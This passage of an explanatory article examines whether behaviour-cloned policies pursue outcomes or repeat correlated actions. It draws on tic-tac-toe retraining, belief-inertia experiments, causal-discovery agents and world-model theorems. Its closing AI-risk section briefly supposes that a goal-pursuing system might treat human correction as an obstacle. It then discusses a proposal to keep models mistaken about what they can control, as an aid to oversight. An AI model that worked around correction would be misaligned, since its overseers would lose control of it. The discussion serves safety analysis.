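Convergence can be slow. In Russo's example with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, the odds of the better action grow by only 2% per round, so the policy needs about 230 rounds to choose it 99% of the time. For tasks with many steps, Brun and Sun prove an upper limit on the number of rounds, but this limit can be extremely large. They note that standard planning methods need far fewer rounds, though small changes to the policy also make training more stable.

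These theorems assume that the trainer can calculate the effect of conditioning exactly. In practice, the trainer has a limited number of games, and a good action may be missing from the winning ones. If the random card players played only 20 games, there would be a 7% chance that none contained three diamonds. A model that copied the winners exactly would then never start with a diamond, in that round or any later one. Russo likewise warns that progress could stall because nothing forces the policy to explore.

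### Tic-tac-toe with and without the first move

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* tests repeated conditioning in tic-tac-toe. The experimenters trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games, each labelled with its result. They then conditioned the model on victory, recorded 10,000 games in which it moved first against an opponent that moved at random, and trained it further on those games. They repeated this step.

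The table shows the average score, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. "Unconditioned" means the same model played without a request to win.

| | Conditioned, moving first | Conditioned, moving second | Unconditioned, moving first | Unconditioned, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.713 | 0.615 | 0.573 | 0.333 |
| After one round | 0.823 | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.328 |
| After two rounds | 0.833 | 0.683 | 0.768 | 0.318 |

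Two rounds of retraining raised the model's score for moving first by 12 points when the experimenters asked for victory and by almost 20 points when they did not. The retraining games did not cover moving second, and the score for that position rose by only about 7 points with the request and fell slightly without it. Retraining therefore improved the model's ordinary play only in the position where it had trained on the results, though the gain for moving second on request suggests that some of what it learned carried over.

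The results are averages over four repetitions, with no report of how much the repetitions varied. They also do not show convergence. The second round added only 1 point to the conditioned policy's score when moving first, and the model still lost or drew some games against random moves. The conditioned and unconditioned policies did not move steadily closer together, although the theorem predicts that they would eventually agree.

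### From imitating winners to reinforcement learning

After a single round of conditioning, the model predicts the actions that past winners took. Those actions depend on what players usually did, how lucky they were and how they played afterwards. Repeating the process replaces past players' results with the model's own, as retraining did in the padlock experiment. Each repetition gives better actions more weight, and this selection gradually fits the policy to the outcome.

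Russo shows that repeated conditioning becomes reinforcement learning when the rounds are small enough. If the trainer collects new games after every small adjustment to the network, imitating the successful ones changes the network in the same direction as REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that directly increases expected reward. The model is still trained to predict recorded actions, but selecting the successful recordings now pushes it towards success.

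That pressure favours whatever the trainer counts as success. If the trainer kept selecting returns of 10 in the coin example, the model would keep betting. With Russo's rescaled returns, the model's odds of choosing the sure payment would grow by a tenth each round, and after 49 rounds it would choose the payment 99% of the time.

The fit also lasts only while the rules stay the same. Suppose that after nine rounds of the card game, three diamonds stop winning but hearts still win half the time. The trained model would still start with a diamond in 99% of games and win fewer than 1% of all games. Conditioning it on success would not help, because its parameters still link success with diamonds. One more round of selection would correct this, since all the winning games would start with a heart.

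## Do cloned policies pursue outcomes or track correlations?

When an action stops working, a deluded or confused clone often goes on repeating it. It is tempting to conclude that the clone never had the expert's goal. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A system that pursues an outcome changes its action when the action stops producing that outcome.
2. Deluded and confused clones don't change their actions when this happens.
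3. Therefore, these clones don't pursue the outcome.

There is plenty of experimental evidence for step 2. A bandit player kept pulling a wrong arm, simulated cars stopped and never started again, one robot lifted an empty gripper, and another ignored a changed instruction.

Step 1 is the weak point, because an agent may repeat a useless action without knowing that it is useless. For example, a passenger who wants to get home will keep waiting at a bus stop if she hasn't heard that the route is suspended. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) allows for this by defining agents as systems that choose actions to achieve a desired outcome and would change their behaviour if they knew that the consequences of their actions had changed. By that definition, repeating a useless action is evidence that a clone isn't an agent only if the clone has registered that the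 action is useless.

### How a false belief can look like a missing goal

Self-delusion can prevent a clone from registering that its actions are failing. In the five-armed bandit, the player that conditions on its own actions is almost certain that the best arm is one that has failed ten times in a row. A player that wanted only rewards and held the same belief would also pull that arm an eleventh time.

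The two players would still differ slightly, because the reward-seeking player would pull the arm every time, whereas the clone would pull it 60% of the time, as the expert did. The clone therefore doesn't maximize reward, even given its false belief. But the expert didn't maximize reward either, and we might still say that the expert was trying to win, though erratically.

The false-belief reply is less convincing for causal confusion. A clone that brakes only when its brake light is on can still see the pedestrian clearly. We could say that it aims to avoid collisions but falsely believes that braking is unnecessary while the light is off. We could equally say that a car that never sets off aims to stand still. Such descriptions are easy to find. *General agents contain world models* (2025) cites Savage's theorem that any system whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality behaves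 as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function (a measure of how good each outcome is) under some set of beliefs. A goal and a belief chosen to fit past behaviour are therefore informative only if they also predict what the system will do next.

### Four probes

Suppose an expert fetches parcels from one of two lockers and always knows which locker to open. A clone trained on recordings of the expert opens the left locker, finds it empty and opens it again. The clone may have a habit of repeating its last action, or it may have the expert's goal and a false belief that the parcel is on the left. The table shows what each explanation predicts under four probes. For comparison, it also includes a system that pursues the parcel and has accurate beliefs.

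| Probe | Habit tied to cues | Expert's goal with false beliefs | Outcome pursuit with accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue (hide the record of the last action) | Stops repeating | Stops repeating if the record caused the false belief | Still finds the parcel if it has other evidence |
| Reveal the hidden fact (the parcel is on the right) | Keeps opening the left locker, unless training paired such messages with actions | Opens the right locker | Opens the right locker |
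| Make the action fail (leave the left locker empty) | Keeps opening it while the cue is present | Keeps opening it until the failures outweigh the false belief | Soon tries the right locker |
| Change which action works, and make the change clear | Keeps using the old action | Switches once it accepts the evidence | Switches |

The argument from failure relies on making the action fail, which is a poor way to tell a habit from a false belief. A policy with a strong enough false belief would keep repeating the action for a long time, just as it would out of habit.

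Revealing the hidden fact θ distinguishes the two possibilities better, but the result must be interpreted carefully. A clone whose training data never mentioned the parcel's location could not have learned what a message about it means, so ignoring the message proves little. If the training data did include such messages, the clone could have learned to open the right-hand locker after the word "right" as another correlation. A model that predicts the expert accurately for each value of θ will act correctly once it learns θ, whether or not it has a goal.

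A test that changes which action works gives the strongest evidence when the new action was never the right response in training. For example, an experimenter could lock both doors and show the clone that a button across the room now releases the parcel. A clone that pressed the button would be doing something no recorded expert had done in that situation.

### Telling an agent the true state

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) revealed hidden facts to language models carrying out household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home described in text. The models sometimes ignored what they had just observed. In one example, an agent saw a knife on a table, then reasoned that it still needed to find a knife and looked elsewhere. The researchers collected 100 such cases from agents trained by behavior cloning (supervised fine-tuning on expert runs) and agents trained by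 reinforcement learning.

To measure what an agent believed about the neglected fact, they added a yes-or-no question to its history, such as whether the key was in the box. They then compared the scores that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer:

belief = y · [(yes − no, with the history) − (yes − no, without it)]

Here y is 1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no, so a positive result means a correct belief. Subtracting the scores obtained without the history removes any general preference for one answer. In a separate check on 100 cases, this measure agreed with the agent's next written thought 96% of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92% of the time when it implied "yes".

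Before the agent acted, its belief about the fact was close to neutral. After it acted, but before it saw the result, it had a strong false belief. Seeing the result weakened this belief only slightly, and the measure stayed negative for both kinds of agent. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. It does not seem to result from a long input, because it persisted in 95% of the cases when they cut the history to the last two turns.

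They then added a description of the true state to the history. The belief measure became positive and the success rate rose markedly, both for agents trained by supervised fine-tuning and for those trained by reinforcement learning. The agents could evidently complete more of the tasks once they had the right information in a form they used. This supports the false-belief reply, since the success rate would not have risen if the agents had lacked the skill.

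The result is weaker evidence about goals. In expert runs, a statement that the knife is on the table is a likely cue for picking it up, so a habit of responding to that cue could produce the same improvement. The experiment also compared agents only with and without the true description. A false description would have shown whether the agents acted on the last sentence regardless of whether it was true. The researchers selected cases in which the agent had ignored an observation, so the persistence of the false belief in those cases does not show how often beliefs resist evidence in general.

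The false belief resembles self-delusion because it appears when the agent acts, before any result comes in. But the agent may simply expect its action to have the usual effect, which is a reasonable way to treat an action as a cause. To find out whether the agent also treats the action as evidence about hidden facts, an experimenter would have to compare actions the agent chose with the same actions chosen by an informed expert.

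Wang and colleagues also trained agents to correct their own beliefs. Before each action, the agent writes down what it expected its last action to do, compares this with what it observed, and rewrites its description of the situation. The table gives success rates with and without this step for a model with 3 billion parameters on tasks unlike those in training. PPO and GRPO are two reinforcement learning algorithms.

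| Training | ALFWorld | VirtualHome (household tasks) | ScienceWorld (school experiments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
| PPO | 54.4% → 58.2% | 23.2% → 35.2% | 51.6% → 62.7% |
| GRPO | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

Besides checking beliefs, the method replaces a long history with a short summary. A rival method that summarizes without checking beliefs reached 64.9% on the ScienceWorld tasks. If that run is otherwise comparable with the GRPO runs, summarizing alone could account for about two thirds of the 18-point gain there. The results also cover only small trained agents, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, and text tasks.

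False beliefs can't explain every failure, because a model can produce correct reasoning and still not act on it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Gemma2 27B, a language model, on a choice among options with unknown rewards. UCB, a standard rule for such tasks, adds a bonus to the options tried least. The model's written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, yet in 58% of those cases it chose the best-scoring option it had already tried instead of the one the rule recommended. Reinforcement learning on smaller versions of the model reduced but did not remove another fault, choosing whichever action appeared most often in the input.

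### Clones that learned to experiment

If cloning could teach only fixed responses to cues, a clone should fail whenever the right action depends on a causal link absent from its training. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a simulated system of five variables, A to E. Some variables influence others, and the links and their strengths change in every episode. The player first has five steps to set variables to 4 or −4 and watch what happens. It then receives a goal, such as "make E as large as possible", and must choose the best variable to set.

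The expert in the recordings sets each variable once, works out the causal links from the results, and then takes the best action for the target. A clone learned to predict these actions across 1,277 possible arrangements of links. In all of them, variable D did not influence variable E, directly or indirectly. In the test, D was either the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from the strongest influence to E, so the clone had to discover a link that never existed in training.

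The clone still earned close to the maximum reward. Lampinen and colleagues found that its choices matched the expert's optimal actions considerably better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had given the highest value of the target variable, or setting the variable most correlated with the target. The clone also had to run the experiments itself, since performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the experimental phase or only let the agent watch the variables change on their own.

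This is the fourth probe in the table, and the clone passed it. Its parameters were fixed, but it chose a new action because its own experiments showed that the action now worked. By the definition used here, that is outcome pursuit, at least within one episode. The same behaviour could also be described as tracking a learned correlation between the results of the clone's tests and the expert's next action. Those results show what the actions cause, so a policy that follows them will change its action when the effects change, just as a policy pursuing an outcome would.

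Self-delusion does not arise here because the expert has no useful information that the clone lacks. The expert starts each episode without knowing the links and sets the variables in an order that doesn't depend on them. Its experiments therefore provide evidence about the links only through their results, which the clone also sees. ASTEROID showed that a model can also learn to search from experts who already know the answer, without maximizing reward, but only by training on its own failed attempts.

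Lampinen and colleagues demonstrated the pursuit of outcomes only in a narrow setting. They supplied the target in each episode, and the expert always experimented first and acted afterwards. They did not test whether the clone would start experimenting again if the causal links changed after the experimenting phase. Generalization also depended on variety in the training data. It was weaker with 428 arrangements of links and poor with 195.

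Lampinen and colleagues ran a related test on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. Its input contained four example games in which a player changed the colour, shape or texture of an object to find out which property earned a reward. The model then had to solve a game in which the rewarded property had never been the rewarded one in the examples. It succeeded well above chance when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. When the example player stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, the model did much worse on games where texture was the answer. The player tested texture last, so none of those examples showed it continuing after two failures.

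Other tests have given mixed results. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier study in which both cloned and reinforcement-learning agents learned the causal arrangements they were trained on but could not handle new ones. Cloning alone can't explain the failure, since the reinforcement-learning agents failed too. The cause may have been too little variety in training, as it was for the clone trained on 195 arrangements.

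In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a machine and four objects, two of which could turn it on. The machine needed either one of those two under one rule and both under the other. The models chose which combinations to test and when to stop. The table shows how often they identified both the objects and the rule.

| | Either object is enough | Both objects needed |
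|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| gpt-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| deepseek-reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| deepseek-chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Human adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |

The second rule is harder because testing one object at a time never turns the machine on, and when two objects together turn it on, one of them could have been enough. Models that were free to experiment did not always draw the right conclusion, although gpt-5 usually did. Newer models may do better. The comparison can't show what cloning contributes, because it does not separate the effects of learning to predict text from those of later training. It also measures whether a model can find a rule, but not whether it would use the rule to reach an outcome.

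### What success under many changes requires

A clone that passes one test of this kind may still fail the next. Richens and Everitt prove that if a system keeps choosing well under a very wide range of changes, its choices contain a causal model of its environment. Someone who knew what the system would do after each change could work out which variables influence which, and how strongly.

The barometer can show how the proof works. When someone pushes the needle down, the probability of a storm is 0.275. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a storm will come and earns 1 if it is right. Experimenters create a storm with probability q, and otherwise push the needle down. They tell the agent q but not which of the two they did. A storm then has probability

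q + (1 − q) × 0.275

The best guess changes from "no storm" to "storm" when the probability of a storm reaches one half, at q = 0.31. An observer who sees the agent's guesses switch there can solve the equation for the 0.275. An agent that mistook the needle for a cause of storms would use 0.8 instead and guess "storm" even at q = 0. The general proof reconstructs the whole causal model from the switching points for many mixtures of changes.

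For almost all tasks that meet the assumptions, the reconstruction is exact if the agent always chooses optimally. If the agent does slightly worse than that, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. The proof assumes that the agent does well under changes to every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe. It also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine the outcome, which includes guessing the weather but excludes driving a car. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to tasks like driving.

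*General agents contain world models* proves a similar result for agents that can reach many different goals. The result does not extend to agents that only have to choose well for the next step, which can be optimal without learning how their actions change the environment. Good choices over short horizons are therefore weak evidence that an agent has a model that could support long plans.

The recordings in the prize-or-frog game are equally consistent with the stagehand case and the hidden-prize case. The theorem therefore implies that training on them alone can't guarantee success under changes that affect the two cases differently. Recordings of experiments can rule out some of the alternatives, which is why the clone in the five-variable system could do so well.

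Neither theorem shows that a successful system has a particular goal. Richens and Everitt take the utility function as given and prove that the same causal model is enough to find the best action for any other utility function defined on the same variables. A model of how traffic responds to braking would help both a driver who wants to avoid accidents and one who wants to cause them. Finding a causal model inside a clone would therefore show that the clone had knowledge it could use to pursue outcomes, but not which outcomes, if any, it pursues.

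### What this means for AI risk

Habits and goals require different precautions. If a system repeats a harmful action out of habit, blocking that action may be enough. A system that pursues a harmful outcome would look for another way to reach it, and might treat human correction as an obstacle. Accurate information would help a system that has a good goal and false beliefs, but it could make a system with a bad goal more dangerous.

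Cloning alone gives weak grounds for expecting a policy to pursue an outcome, because the recordings rarely distinguish pursuing it from repeating the expert's usual actions. The failures on robots and in games show that clones often learn the simpler rule of repeating those actions. But Lampinen and colleagues show that a clone can also learn to adapt its behaviour to keep reaching a target, if the expert demonstrates how to find out what works. Text contains many such demonstrations, including scientific papers and accounts of people fixing software. Lampinen and colleagues also cite Jacob Andreas's argument that predicting text well requires modelling its writers' goals.

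Retraining can correct self-delusion, and *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* suggests that this takes much less data than learning the structure of a task. If so, a clone that looks harmless because it is deluded could become much more capable after a short period of further training. The correction may not always be quick, since agents trained by reinforcement learning in the belief-inertia study still ignored observations. But that study did not establish that self-delusion caused their false beliefs.

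A clone can also do harm without pursuing anything. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* describes an expert stock trader who always profits by using private knowledge. A clone that traded real money without that knowledge would lose on about half its trades and still predict that the next one would succeed. Similarly, a model that copies a person who pursued a harmful goal could carry out the same steps whenever the situation resembled the recordings.

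The behaviour of today's leading AI agents does not settle whether cloning produces goals, because developers have usually trained them on human examples and also on the agents' own outputs, often with rewards for results. An agent could have learned from either stage to work around an obstacle or to repeat a useless action.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* also suggests that developers might deliberately keep some of these limits to help supervise models more capable than their overseers. They would choose training data that makes the simulated agent mistaken about what it can control or which long sequences of actions it could complete. In the three-card game, for instance, a model avoided the best opening because it predicted careless play afterwards. A model with a similar bias might avoid dangerous plans that need many correct steps in a row.

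No one has tested the proposal, and the evidence on self-delusion suggests several ways it could fail. Further training to make a model useful would tend to remove the limits, as a few rounds of selection did in the card game. A user might correct a false belief by stating the truth, or the model might correct it by experimenting. False beliefs also don't reliably make a model cautious, since one that wrongly believed it had no control over a machine might be careless with it.
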